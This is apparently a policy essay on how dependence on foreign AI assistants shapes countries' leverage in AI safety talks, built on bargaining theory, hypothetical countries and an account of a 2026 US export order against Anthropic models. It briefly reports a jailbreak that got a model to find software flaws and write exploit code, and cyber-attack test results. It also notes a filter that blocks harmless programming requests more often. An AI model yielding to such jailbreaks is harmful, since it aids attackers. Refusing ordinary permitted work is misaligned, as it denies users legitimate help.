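The first half of that dilemma is the case for waiting. A government that doesn't know how its economy will use AI can't estimate what a limit on deployment would cost, and it may refuse to sign until it can. Drezner makes the related point that the lags in Ding's theory outlast the political incentives of even far-sighted leaders. A minister who accepts slower AI now to avoid dependence in 15 years would be blamed at once and would probably leave office before the benefit appeared.

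Negotiators can also benefit from not knowing who will gain from the rules. If Arland doesn't know whether it will be a heavy or a light user in 2040, it has a reason to prefer rules that would be tolerable either way. Not knowing whether outside testing works at all gives it no such reason, and more evidence would make agreement easier. Waiting is therefore more useful for questions about the rules than for questions about who will gain from them.

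How long the gaps last affects when countries should negotiate and what rules they should set. If the gaps close within a few years, today's light users should bargain as the heavy users they will soon become, and they have little time before concessions get harder. Uniform rules would suit them reasonably well. But if assistants follow the pattern of most earlier technologies, countries will start using them at increasingly similar times and still differ in how much they use them. No date would then be early for everyone. By a conference in 2027, Belmark might already depend on assistants while Arland does not yet. Waiting for the two countries' interests to align would be pointless, and it would be better for a treaty to set duties that vary with use. For example, a country might have to report more kinds of incident as its public services came to rely on assistants.

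A lasting gap could make such a treaty harder to reach. James Fearon's *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (1998) argues that states bargain harder when they expect an agreement to last, because even slightly better terms would benefit them for longer. Belmark might spend years resisting terms that it would have accepted quickly in a temporary agreement.

Governments could agree early on measures whose burden would be about the same however adoption changes, such as emergency contacts and a common format for incident reports, and set a date for negotiating limits on deployment. They would learn more about their interests in the meantime. But Belmark's tax office and hospitals would also keep reorganising, so by then Belmark might understand its position much better but have less room to refuse.

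## When does dependence weaken a country in a negotiation?

The economist Albert Hirschman set out the basic argument in *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945). A country that gains from trade will make concessions to keep its partner from ending it. The harder the trade would be to replace, the more the country will concede. According to *Barry Eichengreen explains why a book published in 1945*, other economists rarely cited the book when it appeared, but its ideas have since come back strongly.

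Hirschman thought a country could gain influence through trade without subsidies or a plan. His main case was Nazi Germany's trade with central and south-eastern Europe. Germany did pay more than world prices for the region's exports, which looks like buying influence, but it had turned to these countries before Hitler took power, because both it and they had heavy debts and weak currencies. Similarly, a government could exploit Belmark's dependence on AI assistants even if nobody had created it deliberately.

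Hirschman also proposed a measure of how concentrated a country's trade is. Its modern form adds up the squares of each partner's share. If Belmark bought 90 per cent of its AI services from the United States and 10 per cent from China, it would score 0.9² + 0.1², or 0.82, while a country that bought equally from four partners would score 0.25. The index doesn't measure how easily a country could replace a partner, so a country with a single supplier scores the maximum of 1 even if it could switch to another tomorrow.

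Keohane and Nye argued that power comes more from the other side's vulnerability than from its sensitivity, because a threat is much weaker if the target can endure the disruption and then do nearly as well with a replacement. Belmark has two possible substitutes, and with the better one it would have to endure only three months of disruption.

### How outside options divide the gains

Bargaining theory makes this argument more exact. An outside option is what a party gets if no deal is reached. In 1950, the mathematician John Nash proposed a rule for dividing the value that two sides create by agreeing. If each side values money equally, the rule gives each its outside option plus half of what remains:

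user's share = user's outside option + (total − both outside options) ÷ 2

Suppose a supply of AI assistants creates a total value of 100, and the supplier could get 20 by using its computers for other customers. A user with no alternative gets 0 without a deal. The two sides split the remaining 80 equally, so the user gets 40 and the supplier gets 20 + 40, or 60. If the user has an alternative worth 30, only 50 is left to split, and the user gets 30 + 25, or 55.

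| User's outside option | User gets | Supplier gets |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 60 |
| 30 | 55 | 45 |
| 75 | 77.5 | 22.5 |

The last row uses Belmark's better substitute, which offset three-quarters of its loss. All these numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured the real ones.

Nash's rule is to choose the split that maximises the product of the two sides' gains over their outside options. When the user has no alternative, an equal split gives a product of 40 × 40, or 1,600, while giving the user 30 or 50 lowers it to 1,500. Nash showed that this is the only rule that satisfies a few reasonable conditions, such as wasting nothing and treating identical bargainers identically.

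The user with an alternative worth 30 gets 15 more without using that alternative. So a government could benefit from paying for a substitute that its hospitals never switch to, as long as the substitute costs less than the better terms are worth.

*The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling* (Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky, 1986) presents two models in which negotiators make offers and counter-offers, as real ones do. In one they settle because they are impatient, and in the other because they fear that the talks will collapse. Both models lead to roughly Nash's split when the pressure to settle is slight. But Nash's formula must be based on how each side would do after a collapse if that is what they fear, and on how each does while the dispute continues if they are merely impatient.

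This qualifies Keohane and Nye's claim. If a supplier threatens to leave for good, Belmark's position depends mostly on its vulnerability. If the supplier suspends access first and then offers to talk, Belmark negotiates while losing $100 million a month, so its sensitivity matters a great deal.

Patience helps in either case. Muthoo (2000), in *A Non-Technical Introduction to Bargaining Theory*, points out that poor countries are usually more eager to settle than rich ones, which is one reason they get worse terms in trade talks. A party can also prepare, as Margaret Thatcher did when she had Britain's Coal Board build up a year's stock of coal before her government took on the miners' union. The equivalent for Belmark would be an open-weight model that its engineers had already tested on government servers. Unlike coal, the model wouldn't run out, but it would fall further behind frontier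 models every month.

### Control of a hub

Hirschman, Keohane and Nye mostly considered pairs of countries. Farrell and Newman (2019), in *Weaponised interdependence*, looked at networks, where much traffic often passes through a few hubs. Their main example is SWIFT, the messaging service that banks use to arrange international payments. In 1977, about 500 firms in 22 countries used it. By 2016, it had about 11,000 member institutions in more than 200 countries, and a bank that left would have had trouble dealing with the rest.

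A government with power over a network hub can cut others off, which Farrell and Newman call the chokepoint effect, or collect the information that passes through, which they call the panopticon effect. In *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, Drezner (2020) defines weaponized interdependence as using a position in a network to gain a bargaining advantage.

Farrell and Newman argue that a state can exploit other countries' dependence on a network hub only if it has physical or legal control over the hub and the laws and agencies to use that control. In 2019, they judged that the United States met both conditions for collecting information from the internet, but had no domestic institutions for cutting other countries off from it. The United States could both collect information from SWIFT, which has its headquarters near Brussels, and cut countries off from it, but only if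 its European allies agreed.

Closed AI models seem to meet the conditions for a cut-off, since American officials had two of them withdrawn in June 2026. They may also be useful for spying. If Belmark's diplomats use an American assistant to draft their position on a safety treaty, the developer may store the drafts, and the American government may have a legal right to demand them. The American delegation could then know how much Belmark was willing to concede. This is an inference from how hubs work, and a contract or a court might prevent the disclosure.

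The comparison with SWIFT has limits. A bank needs SWIFT because other banks use it, whereas an assistant can write discharge letters in Belmark even if no other country has one, so an assistant should be easier to give up. Farrell and Newman also exclude ordinary commodities with many suppliers from their theory. AI assistants fall between SWIFT and these commodities, because several companies sell them but most of the leading ones are subject to the American or Chinese government. If three American developers compete for Belmark's business, Belmark is better protected against a price rise by one of them, but not against a government order that covers all three.

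Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026), in *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation*, find that a supplier state's power rises disproportionately as its control of the market approaches 100 per cent. A standard economic formula for inputs that can partly replace each other shows why. If buyers switch between suppliers fairly readily (an elasticity of substitution of 3), losing suppliers with half the market raises the cost of the same service by 41 per cent. Losing suppliers with 85 per cent raises it by 158 per cent, and with 95 per cent by 347 per cent. A country that raises the share of its purchases from other suppliers from 5 to 15 per cent would therefore more than halve the cost increase it faces if the dominant suppliers cut it off.

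### Does dependence buy political concessions?

So far the theory explains why a dependent country might pay more for its AI assistants. R. Harrison Wagner argued in *Economic interdependence, bargaining power, and political influence* (1988) that economic dependence doesn't necessarily mean a country will have to give way on other matters.

Suppose Belmark has no alternative, so it gets 40 and the supplier gets 60, and suppose the supplier and its government bargain as one. The supplier now wants Belmark to sign a safety agreement that would leave Belmark 10 worse off. The supplier has already used the threat of a cut-off to set the price, so to get a signature as well, it has to offer something in return, such as a discount of at least 10. If the signature is worth only 6 to the supplier, it won't make that offer.

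If the signature is worth 25 to the supplier, the two sides can reach a deal. The total rises to 100 + 25 − 10 = 115, and Nash's formula gives Belmark 47.5 and the supplier 67.5. Belmark signs in exchange for a discount of 17.5, and each side ends up 7.5 better off than before.

A less dependent Belmark, with an alternative worth 30, would make the same choices. It would start with 55, refuse to sign if its signature was worth 6 to the supplier, and sign for a gain of 7.5 if its signature was worth 25. Dependence affects how much Belmark pays for assistants, but whether it signs depends on whether the supplier would gain more from the signature than Belmark would lose.

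The logic is sound, but it assumes that the supplier has already bargained as hard as it can over price. Wagner notes that a large country that already sets its tariffs to get the most out of trade has no influence left to gain from trade. Conversely, a supplier that charges less than it could has unused leverage. The second case seems closer to the market for AI assistants, where companies set most prices themselves and compete for customers.

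Suppose competition leaves Belmark with 70 and the developer with 30. The developer's government could then demand concessions that reduced Belmark's 70 by up to 30, and Belmark would still do no worse than under hard bargaining. In Clayton and colleagues' model, the government could demand even more, because the target can only accept or refuse the powerful state's demand. With no alternative, Belmark would accept any demand that left it with some of the 70.

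Dependence can bring political power in other models too. In Benson, Smith and Dong's *Economic Dependence, Political Leverage, and War* (2024), states become more dependent on each other over time, which gives leverage in political disputes and may even create incentives for war. Wagner's argument is still a useful check on claims about AI. Before assuming that a supplier will use access to obtain a concession, we should ask why it wouldn't prefer money. One plausible answer is that higher subscription fees would go to the company, so a government can demand a signature from Belmark much more easily than it can collect the money.

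### The cost of making threats

A threat works only if Belmark expects the supplier to carry it out. If Belmark gets 70 and the developer 30, Belmark loses 70 from a cut-off, while the developer loses only 10 because it can still get 20 elsewhere. Those figures alone make the threat believable. The government making the threat might not lose any revenue, though the developer would probably complain.

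Other customers would notice too. If 30 countries responded by moving some of their business elsewhere, at a loss to the developer of 1 each, the total cost of carrying out the threat would rise from 10 to 40. The developer would also lose some of their trust, which would make future sales to public services harder.

The history of SWIFT shows how fear of dependence can lead others to build a rival. In the 1970s, the bank now called Citibank developed its own messaging system and hoped other banks would pay to use it. Farrell and Newman recount that European banks and Citibank's American competitors worried about relying on it, so a group of them built SWIFT together. SWIFT worked so well that it became a hub itself, and governments later used it in the way the banks had feared.

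Clayton and colleagues' simplest model takes this reaction to its extreme, with every country subsidising its own alternative and shutting out the dominant supplier completely. All of them, including the dominant country, would have been better off if nobody had used coercion or defended against it. Real countries are unlikely to go that far with AI, because few could build a good alternative alone. But coercion can still backfire if only some customers leave, because, judging by the market-share figures, losing the last few percentage points of control can greatly reduce a supplier's power.

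A powerful country can gain by limiting its own freedom to make threats. *Comment on Putting Economics Back into Geoeconomics* (2026) interprets the international institutions that the United States built as a promise to limit its threats, which persuaded other countries to take part. It adds that the Trump administration seems to think the system doesn't serve American interests well enough. If other governments reach the same conclusion about American intentions, they have more reason to pay for substitutes now.

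In *Beyond asymmetry*, Hirschman (1978) criticised his own earlier book for leaving out how weaker countries respond. The weaker side may want its freedom more than the stronger side wants control. It can also concentrate on one relationship while the stronger country's attention is spread around the world. Belmark could assign its best diplomats to the American AI contracts for a year, while the official handling Belmark in Washington might have 39 other files.

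### The power of large buyers

In Hirschman's main case, Germany was the stronger country because it bought exports that its neighbours couldn't easily sell elsewhere. An AI developer might be just as reluctant to lose a large group of customers.

In Nash's formula, a supplier has a lower outside option when its buyer is hard to replace. If that option falls from 20 to 0, a user with no alternative gets 50 instead of 40. But a developer that is short of computing power may have many other customers waiting. If it could get 50 by serving them, the same user would get only 25. Belmark therefore has more power when developers have spare capacity than when they are turning customers away.

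Farrell and Newman treat the size of a country's market as a source of power separate from control of a hub. The European Union, for example, depends heavily on foreign AI models but can still set conditions for them. Its AI Act applies to foreign developers that sell there, so an American company must follow the rules or give up the market.

This kind of power affects companies directly and their governments only indirectly. A developer that would lose a tenth of its income has good reason to lobby against a cut-off, but its government may decide that a security concern matters more.

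### Linking access to a safety agreement

Belmark's outside option in a negotiation over access is to do without its usual assistant, but if it refuses to sign a safety agreement, its assistants may well keep running. Suppose that an agreement on outside testing would delay new models, a loss of 10 for Belmark. If other countries sign anyway, Belmark gets most of the protection without that loss, so it has a reason to stay out, and its dependence on assistants doesn't weaken its bargaining position.

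That changes if a supplier state says that countries must sign to keep their access. Belmark must then weigh the 10 against everything it gets from assistants. Tying one negotiation to another like this is called issue linkage, and it is the main way dependence could affect safety talks.

Supplier states can also link threats over AI assistants to threats over other services. In *A Framework for Geoeconomics* (2026), Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger trace a dominant country's power to its ability to coordinate threats across separate relationships. Suppose that losing AI assistants would do Belmark 40 units of harm and losing cloud storage would do it 30. Belmark would refuse a demand that did it 60 units of harm if the supplier state threatened to cut off only one service, but it would give in if the state threatened to cut off both, since it would then lose 70.

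Linkage can also help all sides. The economists Robert Tollison and Thomas Willett argued in 1979 that combining issues can make agreement possible when each deal alone would be too one-sided. If a testing agreement mostly benefits the supplier state and a guarantee of access mostly benefits Belmark, the two countries might sign both as a package after rejecting each separately.

A supplier state often does not need linkage, because it can regulate a closed model at home. If American law required developers to block questions about making biological weapons, the block could apply to users in Belmark whether or not Belmark had signed anything. The supplier does need Belmark's cooperation for things that happen in Belmark, such as hospitals reporting incidents, data centres tracking their chips, and controlling open-weight models on Belmark's servers. But a country that has moved its public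 services to open-weight models has less to fear from losing closed ones, so the threat to withdraw closed models is weakest against some of the users whom the supplier finds hardest to control by other means.

Belmark must also believe that signing will protect its access. If the supplier might withdraw a model next month for an unrelated reason, Belmark has little to gain from making a burdensome promise today. The supplier must also be able to tell whether Belmark is keeping that promise. It could easily check whether Belmark had passed a law on incident reporting, but it would struggle to check whether every hospital was reporting honestly.

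A supplier would not necessarily use this power to make AI safer. A government that wanted its companies to sell more abroad could just as well threaten to restrict access unless Belmark dropped its testing requirements.

### When a dependent country can say no

The damage a refusal does depends partly on the procedure. If negotiators need consensus, any country can hold up the text. Rules about when a treaty takes effect can give countries a similar power. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996, for example, can't take effect until 44 named states have ratified it, so each of them can block it. If an AI treaty needed only the United States and China to take effect, Belmark couldn't block it that way.

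A refusal also matters more if the country could undermine the agreement from outside. A training cap would lose much of its value if Belmark had large data centres and invited developers to use them. Arland has no large data centres, so its refusal would not worry the other countries.

A country can often delay an agreement more easily than refuse one. Muthoo distinguishes an outside option, which is what a party gets if it leaves the talks, from an inside option, which is what it gets while they continue. If Belmark's assistants keep running during the talks, it can wait more easily, and countries in a hurry may offer it better terms. It would have less reason to wait if new models were becoming more dangerous to Belmark.

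Governments can strengthen their position by making it politically damaging to back down. Belmark's prime minister could promise voters never to let foreign inspectors into the country's hospitals, and other negotiators might then drop their demand for inspections. But if the American president had publicly promised inspections, the talks could fail even though both governments would have preferred a compromise.

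### Access and content

Power over access is the ability to decide whether another country can use a model, and on what terms. Power over content is the ability to shape what a safety rule requires, such as which models need testing, who tests them and what counts as a failure. A country can have one without the other, but it can also use the first to gain the second, by threatening to end access unless others accept its draft.

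The European Union has little power over access to American models, but it can write rules that their developers must follow in its market. Arland depends so little on AI assistants that it could ignore most threats and is free to reject rules. However, it has hardly any influence over their content, because its market is small and it has little experience to offer.

Belmark's dependence might even help it here. Its hospitals have used assistants for thousands of referrals, and if they kept good records, its officials would know which failures were common and which ones staff tended to miss. Negotiators drafting a standard for incident reports would need that information. Belmark could write much of the reporting form that every country's hospitals had to use and still sign the agreement under pressure.

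## What does a country lose when its access is cut off?

In June 2026, the American government ordered Anthropic to stop foreigners from using two of its newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The company switched both off for everyone, including Americans, for almost three weeks. The order showed that a government can end other countries' access to a frontier model within hours. Those countries' losses are much harder to establish, because the cut-off was short and users could turn to slightly older models.

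### The order of 12 June

Anthropic itself was already restricting models of this kind. In April, it announced Claude Mythos Preview, which could find and exploit unknown flaws in widely used software, and gave it to about 50 organisations so that they could repair their own systems first. Those named were mainly American technology companies and banks, according to Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026). On 2 June, Anthropic extended the programme to about 150 more organisations, including some in power, water and health care, in over 15 countries (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). The Free Press Journal lists India, Canada, Australia, France, Germany, Japan and South Korea among them.

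On 9 June, Anthropic released a newer model in two versions. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of trusted partners. Fable 5 was available to the public, with filters that pass questions on subjects such as cybersecurity to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8.

The order arrived three days later, at 5.21 on a Friday afternoon, and took effect immediately. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says it covered every foreign national inside or outside the United States, including the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all customers, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Its other models kept running.

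The Commerce Department used an "is-informed" letter, which tells a company privately that it needs a licence for a particular export. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) notes that the department sends such letters fairly regularly to control sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but that this one was unprecedented in breadth. The law firm Mayer Brown, in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), identifies two legal grounds for the letter. The first is a power to impose temporary controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. The second is a power to require a licence when a product might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

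The letter also treated the use of a model over the internet as an export. The department had taken roughly the opposite view of cloud software in three opinions published between 2009 and 2014, and companies had relied on them. A hospital in Belmark that checked American export law before signing its contract would have found little sign of this risk.

The letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic later traced it to a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a "jailbreak", a way around a model's safeguards. They had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic found that weaker models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws. The company had an obvious interest in that result, but the government hadn't published its order or its reasons, so outsiders couldn't properly judge either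 side's case.

Some observers suspected a political motive. Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* that President Trump had told federal agencies in February to stop using Anthropic's models, after the company refused the Pentagon's contract terms. Customers abroad therefore couldn't be sure that fixing the security problem would bring the models back.

On 26 June, a second letter allowed certain trusted partners to use Mythos 5 again, and Anthropic restored access for a group of American organisations. The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. In exchange, Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on rules for future models and report malicious activity. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said the department could reimpose the restrictions (Sobhan, 2026, *US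 lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*).

Fable 5 came back with an extra filter, and foreign customers had no say in adding it. Anthropic says the filter blocks the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases but also stops harmless requests more often during routine programming.

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 was restricted before its release. Two White House offices asked the company to limit the release, which Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes as the first request of its kind. From 26 June, only about 20 government-approved companies could use the model, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). The public had to wait until 9 July. The delay did no immediate damage to existing services because nobody lost a tool they were already using. A longer delay could still leave foreign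 firms steadily further behind the approved ones.

### How other governments reacted

Three days after the order, G7 leaders began a summit in Evian, France. Some delegates talked with American officials about an exemption for "trusted partners", according to Reuters' *G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access for cutting-edge US AI models* (2026). DW's *US curbs Anthropic AI access, raising global concerns* (2026) reports that Britain asked for an exemption and the Americans refused. Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch, but British users still lost access.

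Newsday (2026) reports that the French president, Emmanuel Macron, thought it a "good thing" that American officials recognised the dangers of frontier models, but criticised their response as "strictly nationalist". Macron said France would spend more on its own AI industry in case cooperation failed. DW quotes him warning that customers would not buy American models "if overnight, you can just flip the switch".

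India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, told the summit that democratic countries must have access to models that can protect their critical infrastructure. He also called for common standards and testing frameworks, according to PMIndia's official account (2026). Both leaders objected to one government deciding alone who could use the models, but neither rejected safety rules.

Several European politicians went further and called for Europe to build its own. *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026) reports a warning from the French presidential candidate Bruno Retailleau that a nation dependent on others' technology could be unplugged overnight. Such statements are weak evidence of harm. On 3 June, nine days before the order, the European Commission had published a plan to reduce dependence on foreign technology, and the shutdown gave the plan's existing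 supporters a vivid example.

The United States set conditions for Anthropic but doesn't seem to have demanded anything from these governments in return for access. The episode therefore shows that Washington can cut off access, but not whether France or India would sign a safety agreement to get it back.

### What the cut-off cost users

Nobody appears to have published a measurement of the damage. Nolan quotes the British MP Al Carns as saying that hospitals, companies and researchers had suddenly lost Fable 5. Woodward and Rogoyski write that some businesses stopped mid-task, but they give no figures. Fable 5 had been public for only three days, so few organisations can have reorganised their work around it.

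Most users also had a close substitute, because Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 remained available. Suppose Belmark had moved all its public services to Fable 5, which was worth $100 million a month to it, and Opus 4.8 could do 95 per cent of the work. Losing Fable 5 for 19 days would have cost Belmark about $3 million, but losing every American assistant for that long, with no replacement ready, would have cost about $63 million.

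Americans lost the models too, which made the episode less harmful to other countries. Foreign firms didn't fall behind American competitors, and the American government faced complaints at home. More than 170 technology executives signed an open letter against the order within two days. If Anthropic had been able to block only foreigners, fewer Americans would have had a reason to object, and the restrictions might have lasted longer.

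The closest case to a selective cut-off came in the last days of June, when some American organisations had regained access to Mythos 5 but Anthropic was still negotiating access for its foreign partners. A few days is too short a time to show whether the American organisations gained any lasting advantage.

### Italy's ban on ChatGPT

In an earlier interruption, Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT at the start of April 2023 over privacy concerns. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) used the ban to study over 8,000 programmers on GitHub, a website where people store and share code, in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*.

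They compared the change in Italian programmers' output with the change in Austria and France, where ChatGPT was still available. Their preferred measure was whether a programmer published a release, meaning a finished version of some software, on a given day. Between the Monday and Tuesday before the ban and the same days after it, the chance of a release among programmers who listed an employer or other organisation rose by 0.2 percentage points in Austria and France and fell by 1.0 point in Italy. The method attributes the whole 1.2-point difference to the ban, on the assumption that Italy would otherwise have followed its neighbours.

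The usual chance of a release was 2.4 per cent a day, so a fall of 1.2 points halves it. The paper's claim that Italian developers' output dropped by around 50 per cent is based on this result. The estimate is very imprecise, with a margin of error running from a fall of roughly 10 per cent to one of roughly 90 per cent. There was no clear change in broader measures, such as the total number of actions on GitHub, or among programmers who listed no organisation. Over the next three working days that the study covered, even the effect on releases was too small to distinguish from chance.

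Italians may have recovered by getting around the ban rather than by learning to work without ChatGPT. Use of Tor, which hides a user's location, rose after the ban. So did Google searches for virtual private networks, which can make a user in Italy appear to be abroad. Kreitmeir and Raschky suspect that programmers lost time setting up these tools and then carried on as before. The tools would not have helped in June 2026, because Anthropic had switched the models off everywhere.

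A later version of the study, Kreitmeir and Raschky's *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), replaced the first and reached a different result. Using data on more than 36,000 users, it found that less experienced programmers briefly produced more and better work after losing ChatGPT, while experienced ones became less productive on routine tasks. *Beyond Code* (2025), another study of AI and software development, notes that this version found no significant overall effect on the quantity or quality of output, although programmers resolved noticeably fewer reported problems. *Beyond Code* also notes that the comparison covers only four days on either side of the ban.

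All this evidence is early and comes from much weaker models. ChatGPT was about four months old at the time, and few organisations could have built it into their daily operations. The Italian results apply to a country like Arland, but they tell us little about one as dependent as Belmark. A more recent study, *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (2026), used diaries to study how office workers and other professionals experienced losing access to language models. Diaries can show which tasks people find hard to do alone, but the loss to a whole hospital also depends on how its departments rely on one another.

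### The frontier premium

A country's continuing losses after a cut-off depend largely on the frontier premium, the gap in usefulness between the best models and the cheap or open alternatives. In the earlier example, Belmark's substitute did 80 per cent of a job worth $100 million a month, so the premium was $20 million a month.

An average of 80 per cent can hide large differences between tasks, as these invented figures show:

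| Use in Belmark | Value with the best model ($ million a month) | Value with the substitute | Frontier premium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing discharge letters | 40 | 38 | 2 |
| Checking tax returns | 40 | 34 | 6 |
| Protecting computer networks | 20 | 8 | 12 |
| Total | 100 | 80 | 20 |

Belmark spends the most here on letters and tax returns, but most of the frontier premium comes from network protection. A single score for how far open-weight models lag would not show this difference.

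The premium also changes over time, and how it changes depends on the task. Once a model writes discharge letters as well as any doctor needs, a better model adds little. Next year's open-weight model may reach that standard, and the premium for letters would then almost disappear. There is no fixed standard in a contest with a rival firm or a hacker, for example. Belmark's model could improve every year and still be inadequate if its opponents' models improved faster.

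The June episode didn't test this premium because users who lost Anthropic's newest model switched to its previous one or to a competitor's, all of which were closed American models. A broader order would have forced them to use open-weight models or something less capable, and they would have lost more.

### Are open-weight models good enough?

Many American companies use Chinese open-weight models even though they could buy the best closed ones. In November 2026, the Republican chairs of two committees in the US House of Representatives published a report on the practice. According to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026), the report's examples include Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor. Companies choose these models because they are cheap, effective and easy to customise.

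That is good evidence that the frontier premium is small for some commercial work, since these companies have money at stake and other models to choose from. It doesn't show that the premium is small for everything they do, because a company might use a Chinese model to answer customers' questions and a closed one to write its most difficult software.

The same report suggests that changing models is hard. The chairs call the Chinese models a security risk and warn that removing them later would take years. They were arguing for restrictions, and their warning isn't a measurement. But if it is even roughly right for American companies, which have many alternatives nearby, then three months looks too short for Belmark, and its sensitivity would matter for much longer than the earlier example assumed.

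The chairs want to bar these models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and to build up American open models instead. A Belmark company that supplied the American government might then have to choose between keeping its contract and keeping the barred models as a backup in case of a cut-off.

Sandra Wachter, a professor of technology and regulation at Oxford, doubts that countries need the best models. Wachter told Nolan that if Europe's models are only a few percentage points behind, closing the gap may not justify the cost of a race. Wachter suggests that Europe develop smaller, more efficient models that need less electricity and smaller data centres.

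In *Cut Off*, written before the June order, Leicht argues that "good enough" models will fail middle powers because firms compete with one another and defenders compete with attackers. Leicht accepts that this year's frontier abilities may be very cheap next year, but expects next year's frontier to cost more than this year's. A country that always waits for the cheap version will always be behind. The argument is persuasive for hacking and some industries, but much less so for hospital letters, because Belmark's patients gain nothing if a foreign hospital's letters get worse.

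Open-weight models could also fall further behind. The French AI and Digital Council (2026) thinks that Chinese developers almost certainly caught up partly through distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. It notes that Fable 5 slowed itself down when users tried this. If American developers prevent distillation, the open models that Belmark relies on as insurance may improve more slowly. The companies would be protecting their investment, but a cut-off would then harm other countries more.

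### Falling behind an attacker

Tests of hacking ability give the clearest picture of the frontier premium in computer security. In July 2026, British and American government institutes tested Moonshot AI's open-weight model, Kimi K3. Woodward and Rogoyski report these results:

| Test | Kimi K3 | Leading closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws turned into the most serious kind of attack, out of 41 | 0 | 20 on average |
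| Average progress through a simulated 32-step attack on a company | 17 steps | 28.5 steps |
| Complete attacks in 10 attempts | 1 | 6 or 7 |

The gap is modest on some tasks and very large on others. Kimi K3 got more than halfway through the simulated company network, but never managed the most serious kind of attack on any of the 41 individual flaws. Defenders need similar skills to find weaknesses before attackers do.

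Suppose that Belmark's tax software has 100 unknown flaws. An attacker's frontier model can find 60 of them, and Belmark's open-weight model can find 40 of those 60. After Belmark repairs the 40, the attacker can still exploit the other 20. With the attacker's model, Belmark could have repaired all 60. If the attacker had only the open-weight model, repairing the 40 would have been enough. So the value of Belmark's model depends on which model the attacker is using.

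But most customers don't get the abilities in the right-hand column. The institutes tested the closed models with some safeguards switched off, while Fable 5 sends many cybersecurity questions to an older model. Only trusted partners get Mythos 5. Reuters reported in mid-June that no European bank had access to Mythos. A cut-off could therefore hardly have weakened those banks' defences directly, and their main problem was that they had never been given access.

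Kimi K3's safeguards, by contrast, did not stop it from attempting attacks during the tests. Belmark's security staff could therefore use it to test their own networks in ways that a closed model might refuse, but criminals could also use it to attack Belmark.

Being behind is probably less dangerous today than these tests suggest. Woodward and Rogoyski note that AI-assisted attacks so far have relied on familiar weaknesses, such as default passwords and outdated software, which Belmark can fix without a frontier model. Belmark also benefits when other organisations use one. Anthropic's first partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws, many of them presumably in software that Belmark's hospitals use, and the hospitals can install the fixes even if Belmark has no access to Mythos. But nobody abroad is likely to check the software that Belmark's tax office wrote itself.

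In early June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models as capable as Mythos within 6 to 12 months, and warned that some might release them without safeguards. If that happens, Belmark will find it easier to get such a model, and so will anyone who wants to attack Belmark. The country's defenders would then have to check and repair flaws faster than attackers could exploit them. Anthropic says this work, rather than finding the flaws, is already the bottleneck.

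## Does heavy use make a country more willing to accept AI risk?

People who use AI more tend to expect more benefit from it. It is unclear whether using it also makes them worry less, and in countries with comparable surveys over time, worry has mostly risen along with use. A government's tolerance for risk may still grow, because firms and public bodies that rely on AI assistants have strong reasons to oppose limits on them. But they also have the most to lose from a failure or an attack, so a government may accept some risks and be very cautious about others.

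### What heavy use adds to each side

Suppose a safety agreement would delay the next model by six months for testing. If that model would save Belmark's hospitals and tax office $10 million a month, the delay would cost Belmark $60 million. Arland, which uses assistants a twentieth as much, would lose $3 million. On these costs alone, Belmark should be more reluctant to sign.

But the new model might be faulty. If there is a 10 per cent chance that testing would catch a fault that would otherwise cost Belmark $1 billion, the delay is worth $100 million on average, which is more than it costs. If the same fault would do a twentieth of the damage in Arland, the delay is worth $5 million there. Both countries should accept the delay, because heavy use has multiplied Belmark's gains and losses by the same factor. Heavier use would change whether a country should accept the delay only if it increased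 gains and losses at different rates.

Losses could grow faster because many organisations may rely on the same model and fail together. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate, disrupting airlines, hospitals and banks in many countries at once. China largely escaped because few organisations there used CrowdStrike's software.

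The gains from using AI could have more political influence than the benefits of safety testing, even if they are no larger, because the people who receive them know who they are. Belmark's hospital managers can say what they would lose from a delay, but nobody can identify in advance the patients whom testing would save. In June 2023, more than 150 executives, from companies including Airbus, Siemens and Renault, signed an open letter against the European Union's draft AI Act. Few of these companies could have depended on assistants only seven months after ChatGPT's release, so expecting to benefit from AI was apparently enough to make their executives lobby.

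Familiarity might also make AI seem less dangerous. A nurse who has seen an assistant write a thousand good letters may stop checking for mistakes. Yet an assistant with an error rate of about 3 in 1,000 could still write a thousand faultless letters, and those letters are no evidence of whether criminals could use the same model to attack a power station. But a nurse who has caught a few bad letters may trust the assistant less than someone who has never used one.

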